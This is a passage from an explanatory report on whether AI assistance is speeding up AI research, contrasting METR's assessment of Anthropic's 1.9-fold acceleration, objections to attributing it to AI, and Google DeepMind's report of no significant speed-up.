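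METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been improving on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

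METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's 80% share of the increase would alone have raised it to about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

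Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result surprised many forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also considers the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, whose predictions for 2025 were mostly too early.

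One of the two main objections to the 80% figure comes from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which points out that a lab with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share below 50%. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because running experiments and training released models are different uses of chips. The objection partly depends on what "due to AI" means, since the lab might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not made its researchers faster.

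*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running notes begun that year, raises the other objection. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 looks similar, so it could come from the same improvement in training, made later. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but outsiders cannot tell how well it answers the objection.

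Neither objection disputes that progress became faster. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if extra labour doubled the speed of progress, then computing power was not strictly limiting progress, though it could do so later. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments also grew, the evidence against such a limit is weaker.

METR's assessment gives little information about how much assistants helped in 2025. Its comparison period includes most of that year, so the 1.9 is the ratio between two periods in which Anthropic already used AI. The ratio would be the same whether assistants had made research 10% faster throughout the earlier period or had not helped at all. The faster period began in October 2025, but Lorica notes that METR thought factors other than AI probably played a larger role in the late-2025 acceleration than they did later. The assessment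 is therefore not evidence that the assistants of 2025 doubled the pace of research.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

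The two labs may have differed in their models or in how they used them. The assessments also used different indexes, and Google reported on its own work, whereas METR was an outside evaluator. Google's position is not entirely settled either. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

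AI could have contributed even though the index held steady. Improvements usually get harder to find, so assistants might have kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. A 5% speed-up could also be too small to see in such data. Still, the report is a good reason not to infer faster research from AI's share of the code, which Google put at 75% in 2026.
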